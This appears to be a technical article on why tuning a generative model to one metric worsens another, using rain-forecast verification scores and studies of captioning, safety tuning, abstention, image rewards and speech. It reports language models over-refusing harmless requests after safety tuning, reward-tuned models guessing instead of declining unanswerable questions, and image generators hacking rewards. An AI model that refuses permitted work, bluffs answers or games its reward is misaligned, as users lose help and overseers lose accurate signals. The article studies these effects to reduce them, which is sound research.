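# Conflicting metrics in tuned generative models: why improving one worsens another, and when both can improve

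## Hits, false alarms and the meaning of a trade-off

A generative model, or generator, is a trained model that produces outputs by sampling, so it can return different texts, images or forecast maps for the same input. Developers often tune a generator after its main training to score better on a chosen measure. That measure is usually a proxy metric, a score a computer can calculate in place of the quality people want, such as how well a forecast helps someone decide whether to close a road. Most fields use several proxy metrics, and a generator tuned to do well on one often gets worse on another. Practitioners call this a trade-off, but the word covers situations with different causes, and a remedy for one cause can be useless for another.

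Precipitation nowcasting, the forecasting of rain up to about two hours ahead, is convenient for studying the problem because its main metrics are based on counting. *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) described an early generator for the task. It took radar images from the previous 20 minutes and sampled a possible course of the rain over the next 90. Many samples from the same input form an ensemble, a set of plausible futures that differ most where the weather is hard to predict. Many newer systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a map remains, so different starting noise gives a different map. Ravuri and colleagues reported several metrics, reasoning that no single score can capture everything people want from a forecast, and researchers in the field still do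 so.

### The counts and the metrics

To check a forecast map, a forecaster first picks an intensity that counts as rain (or as heavy rain), which turns every cell of the map into a yes or a no. Comparison with what the radar later observed then leaves four possibilities for each cell. A hit is a cell where the forecast had rain and rain fell. A miss is a cell where rain fell and the forecast had none. A false alarm is a cell where the forecast had rain and none fell, and a correct negative is a dry cell that the forecast left dry. With H, M and F for the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms, the metrics are:

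- Hit rate = H/(H+M), the share of real events that the forecast caught. Other names for it are probability of detection and recall.
- False alarm ratio (FAR) = F/(H+F), the share of forecast events that did not happen. It equals one minus precision, the more common term in machine learning.
- Critical success index (CSI) = H/(H+M+F), the share of hits among all cells where rain fell, or where the forecast had rain, or both.

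A perfect forecast has a hit rate and a CSI of 1 and a FAR of 0. The hit rate leaves out false alarms and FAR leaves out misses, so *Forecast verification*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization working group JWGFVR, recommends using the two together. CSI penalises both kinds of error but does not show which kind caused a poor score.

None of the three metrics uses correct negatives. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* tabulates a set of tornado forecasts from 1884 that shows why. The forecaster, Finley, had 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct negatives, so 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. A critic pointed out that never forecasting a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time. CSI avoids this problem, because Finley's forecasts score 28/123, or 0.23, while a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero.

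Finley's table also shows the difference between two quantities with similar names. The false alarm ratio is false alarms divided by forecast events, here 72 out of 100, or 72%. The false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by non-events, here 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%. Someone who mistook the rate for the ratio would think these forecasts were excellent. The gap is smaller for more common weather. In JWGFVR's invented year of daily forecasts, with rain on 105 of 365 days, the ratio is 32% and the rate is 15%.

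Professionals regularly confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. Barnes and colleagues did so in an article they later corrected in *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009). For the correction, they surveyed American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 articles that used the terms did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. They recommend that authors state how they calculate their statistics. Yu, Lin and Li (2026) give the formula for FAR in *AlignPre*, a rain generator tuned on forecast scores, and it is the formula for the ratio.

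A published score usually combines many such tables. Yu and colleagues add up the counts over the test set, separately for each rain intensity and each lead time (how far ahead the forecast is), and then average the resulting scores. These averages have the suffix -M, as in CSI-M and FAR-M. Rare events tend to have lower CSI whatever the forecaster does, so the average can hide a wide range of scores. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that *NowcastDiT*, another rain generator, has an overall CSI of 0.324 on SEVIR, a collection of American storm radar data, and a CSI of 0.075 for the heaviest rain.

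### Four forecasts of the same rain

Suppose rain falls on 100 cells of a large map. The original forecast marks 120 cells and gets 60 hits and 60 false alarms, which leaves 40 misses. Its CSI is 60/160, or 0.375, and its FAR is 60/120, or 0.50.

The forecaster could have been less cautious and marked 50 more cells, each with a 40% chance of rain. On average 20 of these turn out wet and 30 dry, so this wide forecast has 80 hits and 90 false alarms. CSI rises to 0.421, but FAR worsens to 0.529. Or the forecaster could have been more cautious and unmarked 40 cells of the same kind, removing 16 hits and 24 false alarms. This narrow forecast improves FAR to 0.45 but lowers CSI to 0.324. A better forecaster gets 75 hits and 50 false alarms for the same weather, and this skilful forecast has a CSI of 0.50 and a FAR of 0.40.

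| Forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | CSI (higher is better) | FAR (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 40 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Wide | 80 | 20 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.421 | 0.529 |
| Narrow | 44 | 56 | 36 | 0.44 | 0.324 | 0.45 |
| Skilful | 75 | 25 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The first two changes form a trade-off because only 40% of the added cells are right. Half of the cells in the original forecast were right, so adding these cells raises FAR. CSI has a lower break-even point. Hits and misses always add up to the 100 wet cells, so CSI equals H/(100+F), and the 50 extra cells add 20 to the numerator and 30 to the denominator. Since 20/30 is more than the original CSI of 0.375, CSI rises. Adding any cell with a chance of rain between about 27% and 50% to the original forecast raises CSI and worsens FAR. Both metrics improve if the chance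 is above that range and worsen if it is below.

Forecasters have long known that predicting an event more or less often can improve one score at the expense of another. JWGFVR's guide warns that issuing more "yes" forecasts can artificially improve the hit rate, and EUMeTrain's training page *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)* notes that deliberate underforecasting keeps FAR down at the risk of more misses. Yu and colleagues describe the same tension in generators, where larger predicted rain areas improve CSI and more conservative ones improve FAR. Neither approach is wrong in itself, and the choice depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

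### The Pareto frontier

The original, wide and narrow forecasts use the same knowledge of the weather and differ only in how likely rain had to be before the forecaster marked a cell. Whenever one of the three beats another on one metric, it does worse on the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable results in which no metric can improve without another getting worse. If this holds for the three forecasts, given what the forecaster knew, they lie on the frontier, and going from the original to the wide or narrow forecast is a move along it.

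Such a move requires no training. *Diffusion-Based Refinement for Kilometer-Scale Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) uses an ensemble of 30 forecast maps and raises an alarm for a cell when a large enough share of the maps exceeds the chosen intensity. Varying that share from 0.2 to 0.7 changed the CSI, even though the ensemble stayed the same. The share that gave the best CSI was lower for heavy rain than for light rain, because fewer maps reach a high intensity and requiring a large share discards the signal from those that do.

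A forecast can also lie inside the frontier, where both metrics can still improve. Suppose the forecaster adds to the original forecast 50 cells that each have only a 10% chance of rain. This adds 5 hits and 45 false alarms, giving a CSI of 0.317 and a FAR of 0.618, both worse than before. Unmarking those cells improves both metrics and moves the forecast closer to the frontier.

The skilful forecast beats the other three on both metrics, but it is harder to classify because its 75 hits and 50 false alarms have two possible explanations. The first forecaster may have misread radar images that already contained everything needed for the better forecast. In that case, the original forecast was inside the frontier, and the skilful one is a move towards it. Alternatively, the better result may have required a new radar or another source of data that the first forecaster did not have. In that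 case, the frontier itself has moved, and the new forecaster faces a new choice between marking more cells and marking fewer.

The results a generator can achieve depend on what can be changed. If the generator is finished and only its alarm rule can be adjusted, the achievable results form a narrow curve. Retraining the same generator makes a larger set of results achievable, and adding new data makes the set larger still. A forecast can therefore be among the best achievable by adjusting the alarm rule, yet retraining could improve both metrics. Even when both could improve, tuning may still improve one and worsen the other. An experiment in which CSI rises while FAR worsens therefore does not prove that improving both was impossible.

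### Tuning with rewards and with preferences

Reward tuning is further training that makes outputs with a high numerical score more likely. A common method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models that solve mathematics problems ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained). In each round, the generator receives a new input and samples a group of outputs, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*. A reward function scores each output. An output's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting the effect of any single update.

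For rain forecasts, the reward can be computed from observed weather. In NowcastDiT, Xu and colleagues give the generator a past radar sequence whose continuation is known, sample a group of forecasts and score each against that continuation. Their reward combines CSI at several intensities with two measures of how closely the forecast resembles the true radar image. One of these is LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, so lower is better.

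The forecasts in the table show how the choice of reward affects this process. Suppose a generator samples a group of three: the original, the wide and the narrow forecast. With CSI as the reward, the advantages are about +0.05 for the original, +1.20 for the wide and −1.25 for the narrow forecast, so training favours wide forecasts. With low FAR as the reward, they are −0.21, −1.11 and +1.32, so training favours narrow ones. In both cases, the advantages depend only on the ranking within the group and the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. If the group contains no forecast as good as the skilful one, this round of training has no such forecast to reinforce.

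Preference tuning does without numerical scores. It trains on pairs of outputs for the same input and makes the preferred output more likely relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the best-known version, DPO, for language models, with people choosing the better of two texts. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning, the reference model, and minimises this loss over the pairs:

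loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(w)/p_ref(w)) − log(p(l)/p_ref(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred output and l is the other, p is the probability the tuned generator assigns to an output, p_ref is the probability under the reference model, and β is a positive constant. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start of tuning the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred output gains probability relative to the other. Pairs that the generator still ranks in the wrong order have the greatest influence on each update.

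In rain forecasting, a formula can be used to pick the preferred outputs. Xu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *SynCast*, sampled several forecasts for each input, added their average as another candidate, and calculated CSI and FAR for every frame (a single map in a forecast sequence). For each metric, they put the best frame at each lead time into a preferred sequence and the worst into a dispreferred one. Tuning on these pairs requires output probabilities, which a diffusion model does not give exactly, so the method estimates them from how well the model removes noise. If the candidates were the wide and narrow forecasts from the table, the wide one would be preferred for CSI and dispreferred for FAR. In line with this, tuning SynCast's generator on either metric alone improved that metric but worsened the other.

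### What the KL penalty does

Both kinds of tuning usually include a brake. The KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) is a cost that grows as the tuned generator's output distribution moves away from the reference model's. The target of tuning then becomes

average reward − β × KL(tuned model, reference model)

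where β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues restate a known result about this target. The best possible tuned model takes each output's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by e raised to the power (reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Take two forecasts that were equally likely before tuning and whose rewards differ by 0.1. With β at 1, the better forecast ends up 1.1 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.1 it is 2.7 times as likely, and with β at 0.01 about 22,000 times, which for practical purposes means that the generator has stopped producing the other one. DPO comes from the same result, rearranged so that preference pairs can replace the reward, and this is why β and the reference model appear in its loss.

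Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model trained to imitate human judgement is accurate only for outputs like those it has seen, and the penalty keeps the generator near them. The penalty also preserves variety by keeping the generator from collapsing onto a few high-scoring outputs. The second reason applies to rain forecasts too, even though CSI needs no model of human judgement. An ensemble whose members are all alike gives no measure of forecast uncertainty. Yu and colleagues add a related penalty on distance from the reference model because tuning on forecast scores alone risks producing such an ensemble.

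Implementations of the KL penalty differ. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), older methods subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO normally adds it to the training loss. *DeepSeekMath* set its coefficient at 0.04. The GRPO objective in the body of the NowcastDiT paper has no KL term, only the limit on single updates. These details matter for trade-offs because a KL penalty measures how far the generator has moved from the reference model, regardless of which metric has worsened. FAR can rise clearly even when the generator has moved only a modest distance.

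The formula for the best tuned model only reweights outputs that the reference model could already produce, so an output with zero probability before tuning still has zero probability afterward. An early experiment in *DeepSeekMath* is consistent with this. After reward tuning, the answer that a majority of samples agreed on was correct more often, but the chance that at least one sample was correct did not improve, which suggests that tuning mostly made good answers more frequent. The experiment used one language model with 7 billion parameters, and it does not settle what longer or different training can add.

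### Three explanations

Tuning can improve one metric and worsen another for three reasons, and more than one can apply to the same generator. First, the metrics themselves may conflict, because no output achievable with the available information would do better on both. Second, the tuning procedure may create the conflict, because outputs better on both metrics were achievable but the choice of reward, pairs or training steps led the generator away from them. Third, the metrics may be poor stand-ins for the goal, so that a score can rise or fall without a matching change in the quality people want.

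## What happens when one metric is tuned alone

The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from tuning a generator on one metric and then measuring another not used in training. SynCast's single-metric runs did this for rain forecasts, and researchers have run similar tests on captions, answers, images and speech. The second metric usually got worse, by an amount that depended heavily on what else was in the reward or training data.

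### Captions that name fewer objects

Models that describe pictures often mention objects that are not there. Researchers measure this on photographs whose contents people have listed, so they can count errors the same way as in rain forecasting, with an omitted object as a miss and an invented one as a false alarm.

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, and four public versions of it that other groups had preference-tuned to invent fewer objects. The groups built their preference data differently. For example, RLAIF-V used feedback from other AI models, while CHAIR-DPO used a reward based on CHAIR, the standard measure of invented objects. Lee asked all five models to describe the same 500 photographs in detail.

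| Model | Hit rate | FAR | CSI | Different objects per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.805 | 0.264 | 0.62 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 0.684 | 0.074 | 0.65 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 0.651 | 0.073 | 0.62 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 0.660 | 0.114 | 0.61 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 0.762 | 0.215 | 0.63 | 2.8 |

All four tuned models have a better FAR and a worse hit rate than the original, like the narrow forecast in the previous section. CSI, which can be calculated from the other two columns, barely changes. Lee used F1, an average of precision and recall that always ranks models in the same order as CSI, and found no significant gain for any of the four. The tuned captions name fewer different things but are not much shorter, at 75 to 93 words compared with 90 for the original.

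A model can become more cautious in this way without any tuning. LLaVA writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it scores every possible next token, including the one that ends the text. Adding a constant to the score for ending makes captions stop sooner. Lee raised this constant until the original model's hit rate fell to that of a tuned model, then compared how often the two models invented something. Early stopping alone reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement, 77% of CHAIR-DPO's and 86% of CSR's. On a second set of 500 photographs, the shares were 58%, 61% and 74%. These three models still invented less than the original at the same hit rate, so some of their improvement was genuine. HA-DPO, which had improved least, had no measurable advantage left.

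When Lee lowered the score for ending a caption, so that the three most improved models wrote more, they recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost hit rate. About 95% of the additional mentions were of objects they had already named. The original model's caption of the same photograph, however, contained about half of the objects the tuned models had missed. Lee therefore added to each tuned caption the objects that only the original had named and had been confident about. On new photographs, this brought the hit rate to within one percentage point of the original's, with a FAR 1.1 to 5.2 points lower than the original's. The original was therefore not on the frontier for anyone able to run both models.

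A fifth tuned version, POVID, did not lose hits in Lee's tests, but it reduced invented mentions by only 0.72 percentage points. *KuaFu* (2026) provides a better counterexample from a different task, answering questions about long records of user behaviour. Its model was tuned with a reward that penalised both omissions and fabrications and also scored completeness. Fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5% on 1,000 questions, while completeness stayed at about 91.5%. This probably worked because the reward covered more than one metric, so the model no longer gained by leaving things out.

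### Refusing harmless requests

Safety tuning can also make a language model too cautious about answering. It teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but the model may then decline harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Researchers call this over-refusal. Developers have tried for years to make models both helpful and harmless. Bai and colleagues published data in 2022 for training an assistant toward both goals, and safety researchers still take harmful prompts from it.

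One of the largest measured effects comes from López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*. They wanted Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary political questions. They trained it to imitate refusals of about 40,000 manipulative requests, without rewards or preference pairs. The model itself had written most of these refusals when instructed to refuse. After four passes through the data, it refused 84.8% of harmful political requests, up from 9.5%. Unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest that look dangerous, up from 2%.

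That was the most extreme of their configurations, because its training data contained only refusals. Adding about 5,000 harmless requests with normal answers made a large difference. In one matched comparison, the model refused 15.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts when the answers came from an outside data set and 5.2% when they came from the model itself, although unsafe responses rose modestly. The team also wrote pairs of requests on the same topic, one manipulative and one innocent. Training on innocent requests from such pairs made the trade-off much more favorable, cutting refusals of new innocent requests from 32.9% to 4.2% while refusals of manipulative ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%.

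Over-refusal can be lower still. López-Ávila and colleagues quote the published results of ThinkSafe, an earlier recipe for the same model that used harmful requests of all kinds. With that recipe, the model's unsafe rate averaged 5.6% across the same three tests, and its over-refusal rate on XSTest was 1.2%. A deployer who can accept that unsafe rate therefore gives up very little helpfulness, at least by this measure.

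*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why refusals spread. A training step on one prompt also changes the model's response to other prompts, roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are (a prompt's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters). In a small Qwen model, harmful prompts and harmless prompts that only looked harmful had very similar gradients, and this similarity hardly changed during safety tuning. Training the model to refuse the harmful prompts therefore also made it more likely to refuse the harmless ones. The measurement used only 25 prompts of each kind, but it fits the paper's experiments, where the two refusal rates rose together. Even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% partway through training.

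If similarity is the cause, teaching the model to tell harmful and harmless prompts apart before safety tuning should reduce refusals of the harmless ones. With ordinary safety tuning, Qwen2.5-7B gave safe responses to 95% of harmful prompts, but it refused 34% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 66% of those in OR-Bench, a larger set of the same type. Lu and colleagues added an earlier training stage that pushed the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts apart. Refusals fell to 7% on XSTest and 29% on OR-Bench, while safe responses to harmful prompts stayed almost unchanged at 94%. The OR-Bench result is the fairer test, since the added stage had used the XSTest prompts. The new model did slightly worse on ordinary requests, where an AI judge preferred its answers 45.8% of the time and 50% would be a tie.

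Other studies also suggest that over-refusal depends on the training examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports fewer false refusals from models trained only on explanations of why a request is harmful than from models trained on explicit refusals, at every data size from 256 to 2,048 examples. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models still over-refused strongly when their training included ordinary harmless data, but considerably less when it included harmless requests with the same suspicious words as the harmful ones.

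### Guessing when there is no answer

Tuning for correct answers tends to cause the opposite problem. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, reward-tuned four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. But every problem had an answer, so a correct answer earned 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", earned 0. Even a guess with a one-in-fifty chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know", so training makes guessing more likely.

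The researchers then asked unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a necessary number removed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of one set before tuning and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell for all four models on all three sets, and no tuned model declined more than 16% of any set.

Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward, largely prevented this. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the same word problems and nearly all the unanswerable factual questions in another set, although its training had covered only mathematics. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 85% instead of 90%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, however, hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data.

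*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested copies of Tülu, an open language model, that its developers released after each stage of training. The model's ability to recognise unanswerable questions tended to improve as it learned to imitate good answers and during preference tuning, then fell after reward tuning on mathematics and instruction-following tasks that a program can check. *KARL* (2026) describes the same tendency for checkable rewards in general.

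Even the gain in accuracy can be misleading. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-R1, a model tuned for reasoning, attempts far more questions than its predecessor DeepSeek-V3, but has only modest accuracy on the additional ones. The extra attempts are like the 50 extra cells in the wide forecast, which added hits but lowered the share of correct predictions. They still raise a score that counts correct answers and ignores wrong ones.

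Tuning a model to decline more often has the opposite effect. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of whether models decline when they should, tests Trust-Align 3B, which its developers tuned to abstain. The model correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was tuned from, but it attempted only 43.6% of answerable ones. Two similar models showed comparable tradeoffs. When plotted with 40 configurations of other models, all three lie on or near the existing frontier. Tuning made them decline more often without making them much better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

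### Images tuned to match their text

Image generators do not have such clear hits and false alarms, so developers mostly tune them on scores from other models. A common choice is CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tuned an image generator on CLIP alone and tracked three other scores: ICT, which also concerns the match with the text, and HPS and HP, which predict human preferences. The changes from the original model were:

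| Score | After 200 steps | After 300 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Nearly half of the CLIP gain came in the first 200 steps, when the preference scores hardly moved. Between steps 300 and 400, CLIP gained less than one percentage point and HP lost more than three. This timing fits the claim that the conflict appears once the easy improvements have run out, which is narrower than the intrinsic conflict Ba and colleagues infer from the table. In another of their tables, which compares the best saved version of each tuned model on a standard set of prompts, the CLIP-only model had a CLIP score 5.4% above the original's, a higher average HPS and almost the same HP. This supports the narrower claim, because the averages show little sign of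 a trade-off at that point in training.

Other single-target runs on images showed no general fall in the remaining scores either. GenEval tests whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) used it as the only reward, without a KL penalty, and the tuned generator improved on five other quality and preference scores and did slightly worse on a sixth, which measures aesthetics. With PickScore, a predictor of human preferences, as the reward instead, all the other reported scores rose. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) also raised GenEval scores without lowering image quality or preference scores. In its human-preference runs, however, leaving out the KL penalty made the images for a prompt look much alike, even though the quality scores did not fall.

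### Tuning on several image rewards

One alternative is to tune on several rewards at once, usually through a weighted sum, which multiplies each metric by a fixed weight and adds the results. Ba and colleagues argue, for two reasons, that this does not stop reward hacking, in which scores keep rising while people find the images worse.

The first is that prompts differ in the highest score they allow. The researchers generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of ICT scores varied widely between prompts. Common tuning methods nevertheless minimise a loss of the form

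loss = C − (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …)

where each R is a reward, each w its weight, and C a constant that stands for the best possible total and is the same for every prompt. On a prompt where good images cannot reach that total, the argument runs, the generator can get closer to it only by exploiting flaws in the reward. Strictly speaking, the value of C makes no difference, because subtracting from a constant leaves the gradient unchanged. What matters is that this loss never stops pushing for a higher reward, even on a prompt whose images are already as good as they can be.

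The second reason is that some rewards are unreliable. When the team checked how often each score picked the image that people had preferred, CLIP was right 60% of the time, HPS 73%, ICT 88% and HP 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. An unreliable reward allows more images that score well but look bad, and adding it to a sum of rewards gives the sum the same weakness. *Strong Reward Only*, a related paper on the same method, states that the benefit of combining rewards depends on how reliable they are. The ranking of the four scores warrants some caution because ICT and one of the two data sets in this check come from an earlier paper by the same group.

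Their own method, PG-OT, gives each prompt a target it can reach. Before training, the method uses the original generator to make 50 images for each prompt and scores them on every reward. The images on the Pareto frontier of these 50 become the prompt's target. During training, the method compares new images that fall short of this frontier with the images on it using optimal transport, which finds the way to move one set of points onto another with the smallest total squared distance between their scores. Training reduces this total, so the push weakens as an image approaches its target.

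A second part of the method removes unreliable rewards. GPT-4o, a model that can read images, checks the generator's output at fixed intervals for early signs of exploitation. If it finds any, the system drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier saved version. In a separate test on 200 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time. Only the ICT and HP rewards remained after this process. In the last stage, each image's targets are other new images for the same prompt that score better on the remaining rewards, so the targets can improve along with the generator.

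Averages can hide losses on individual images, so Ba and colleagues counted how many images beat the original model's image on several rewards at once. If each comparison were a coin toss, 25% of images would win on two out of two rewards and about 6% on four out of four.

| Tuned on | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 23.8% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
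| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sums of all four (range over four sets of weights) | 26.2–29.5% | 12.4–13.4% | 2.6–3.7% |
| PG-OT | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

PG-OT did best in every column, although it had an advantage in the first because its last stage trains directly on ICT and HP. It still improved all four rewards for only about one image in six, and its images had the better CLIP score only 44% of the time. The human comparison is more persuasive. Ten annotators judged images for 300 prompts, and they preferred PG-OT's images to the original model's 76% of the time, to those from one of the weighted sums 80% of the time, and to those from the model tuned on HP alone 61% of the time.

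Tuning on HP alone, a reliable reward, improved more images on all four scores than tuning on any of the weighted sums did. A single target is therefore not always worse than several, and the choice of target can matter more than the number of targets.

### Clear speech with flat intonation

Developers of text-to-speech systems often use automatic transcription as a reward. A speech recogniser transcribes the generated audio, and a program counts the characters that differ from the intended text. This gives the character error rate, which does not measure melody or rhythm.

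Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, tuned a Korean text-to-speech model with GRPO. (Prosody means the pitch, rhythm and phrasing of speech.) The reward combined a low character error rate with the likelihood of the generated audio. On 50 lines from real call-centre conversations, errors fell from 2.90% to 2.20%, the lowest rate of any system in the study, but pitch varied less. Listeners also compared pairs of recordings blind and chose the one that sounded more natural. The researchers converted 596 such votes into Elo ratings, and the tuned model scored 754, down from 1150 before tuning, and came last of the nine rated systems. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that large means listeners would choose the untuned model about nine times out of ten.

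Rewarding similarity to the target speaker as well brought the rating back up only to 879, and the error rate jumped to 42.6% because the model often did not stop generating speech. Preference tuning on human choices worked better. After two rounds of 200 pairs each, the rating was 1190 and the error rate was 3.60%. The 40-point gain over the untuned voice is too small to be sure of with so few votes. Tuning for naturalness reduced accuracy, just as tuning for accuracy had reduced naturalness, but the loss was far smaller.

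*VoiceTTA* (2026), which adapts a voice to a short sample of someone's speech, also found a conflict in both directions. With intelligibility as the only reward, 3.10% of words came out wrong and the similarity to the speaker's style was 0.43. With only rewards for style, the similarity was 0.67 and the error rate was 7.04%. Using all the rewards together gave an error rate of 3.12% and a similarity of 0.64, both close to the best single-reward results, so most of the conflict between the single-reward runs was avoidable.

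In an experiment on Japanese speech with a similar reward, no other metric seemed to get worse (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards*). The recogniser transcribed the speech in kana, the Japanese script that spells out pronunciation. Errors in reading kanji, the characters whose pronunciation depends on context, fell from 10.8% to 7.2%. Similarity to the speaker stayed at about 74 on the researchers' scale, and four automatic predictions of sound quality rose slightly. These runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. Without the penalty, the kana reward more than doubled the average length of the output within a few thousand steps.

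The two experiments may be compatible. Zhu and colleagues did not measure intonation or ask listeners for their opinions, so their model's voice may have become flatter undetected. Alternatively, the KL penalty may have preserved the intonation. Shin and colleagues do not mention using one for their GRPO runs. Repeating the Korean experiment with the penalty would help show which explanation is right.

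### Common features, and the possibility of forgetting

When the second metric fell, the training signal usually did not penalize the decline, and one broad change in behavior raised the first metric on many inputs at once. The caption models named fewer things, the safety-tuned models refused any request that looked dangerous, the mathematics models stopped giving "I don't know" as an answer, and the Korean voice became more even. Several of these changes amount to moving a threshold, as with the wide and narrow forecasts. The second metric fell less when training included examples that called for the opposite behavior, such as innocent political requests or unanswerable problems, and, in the CLIP runs, when training stopped earlier.

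A second metric can also fall because of forgetting. Any further training changes parameters that serve many abilities, and an ability that the new data do not exercise may decay. This could lower the second metric even if the two metrics were perfectly compatible. *RL's Razor*, a 2025 paper cited by López-Ávila and colleagues, links forgetting to how far the tuned model's outputs have moved from the original's. A control run that tunes the same model for just as long on an unrelated target would help to separate forgetting from a conflict between the metrics, because it would show whether the second metric falls anyway.

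The image experiments include something close to such a control. Ba and colleagues tuned the same generator in the same way on HP instead of CLIP, and its images then beat the original's on HPS 57% of the time, compared with 47% after tuning on CLIP. Further training in itself therefore does not explain the lower preference scores. Similarly, Tülu got better at abstaining during its earlier training stages, which suggests that something specific to the last stage caused the later loss.

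Forgetting is harder to rule out in the speech case. The Korean voice model learned its conversational style from only 18 hours of recordings, and the reward tuning that followed used 1.6 million texts. A style learned from so little data might fade during any long training that did not reinforce it.

Mixing unanswerable problems into the mathematics models' training changes what the reward favours, but it also gives the models practice at declining, which would prevent forgetting. The remedy therefore does not show whether the reward or forgetting caused the fall in refusals. Part of the fall may also be a failure to follow the requested format, because Shi and colleagues counted a refusal only if the final answer was exactly "I don't know". A tuned model that pointed out the missing information in other words would have been counted as guessing.

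The conclusion is firmest for captions. Lee's early-stopping test changes no parameters, so the original model cannot have forgotten anything. Yet it correctly named fewer objects and invented fewer, achieving more than half of the improvement of three tuned models. Forgetting could still explain some of the objects that those models left out even when Lee made them write more.

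## First explanation: the metrics themselves conflict

The second metric in these experiments may have worsened because improving both was impossible, so tuning could only choose between them. The clearest argument for this view comes from rain forecasting, where CSI and FAR are simple functions of the same counts and a short calculation shows exactly where they conflict.

### The weight of a false alarm

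Yu and colleagues give the calculation in an appendix to AlignPre. They compare a new forecast with the reference model's forecast for the same weather. Let H₀, M₀ and F₀ be the reference's hits, misses and false alarms, and H, M and F those of the new forecast. Rain fell on the same number of cells, P, in both cases, so every extra hit means one miss fewer, and CSI equals H/(P+F). Subtracting the reference's CSI from the new one gives

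CSI − CSI₀ = −[(M − M₀) + κ₁(F − F₀)] / (P + F), with κ₁ = H₀/(P + F₀)

The denominator is positive, so the sign depends only on the bracket. The new forecast therefore has a better CSI exactly when M + κ₁F is lower than it was for the reference. The same steps for FAR give

FAR − FAR₀ = F₀[(M − M₀) + κ₂(F − F₀)] / [(H + F)(H₀ + F₀)], with κ₂ = H₀/F₀

so FAR improves exactly when M + κ₂F falls. Neither result is an approximation, and both hold for large changes as well as small ones. For FAR, the reference must have at least one false alarm and the new forecast must mark at least one cell.

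Both comparisons reduce to a weighted count of errors, in which a miss has weight 1 and a false alarm has weight κ. The weight κ₁ is the reference's CSI, because P + F₀ is the sum of its hits, misses and false alarms. The weight κ₂ is its number of hits per false alarm. The two fractions have the same numerator, and κ₁ has the larger denominator. A false alarm therefore has more weight under FAR than under CSI, as long as the reference has any hits.

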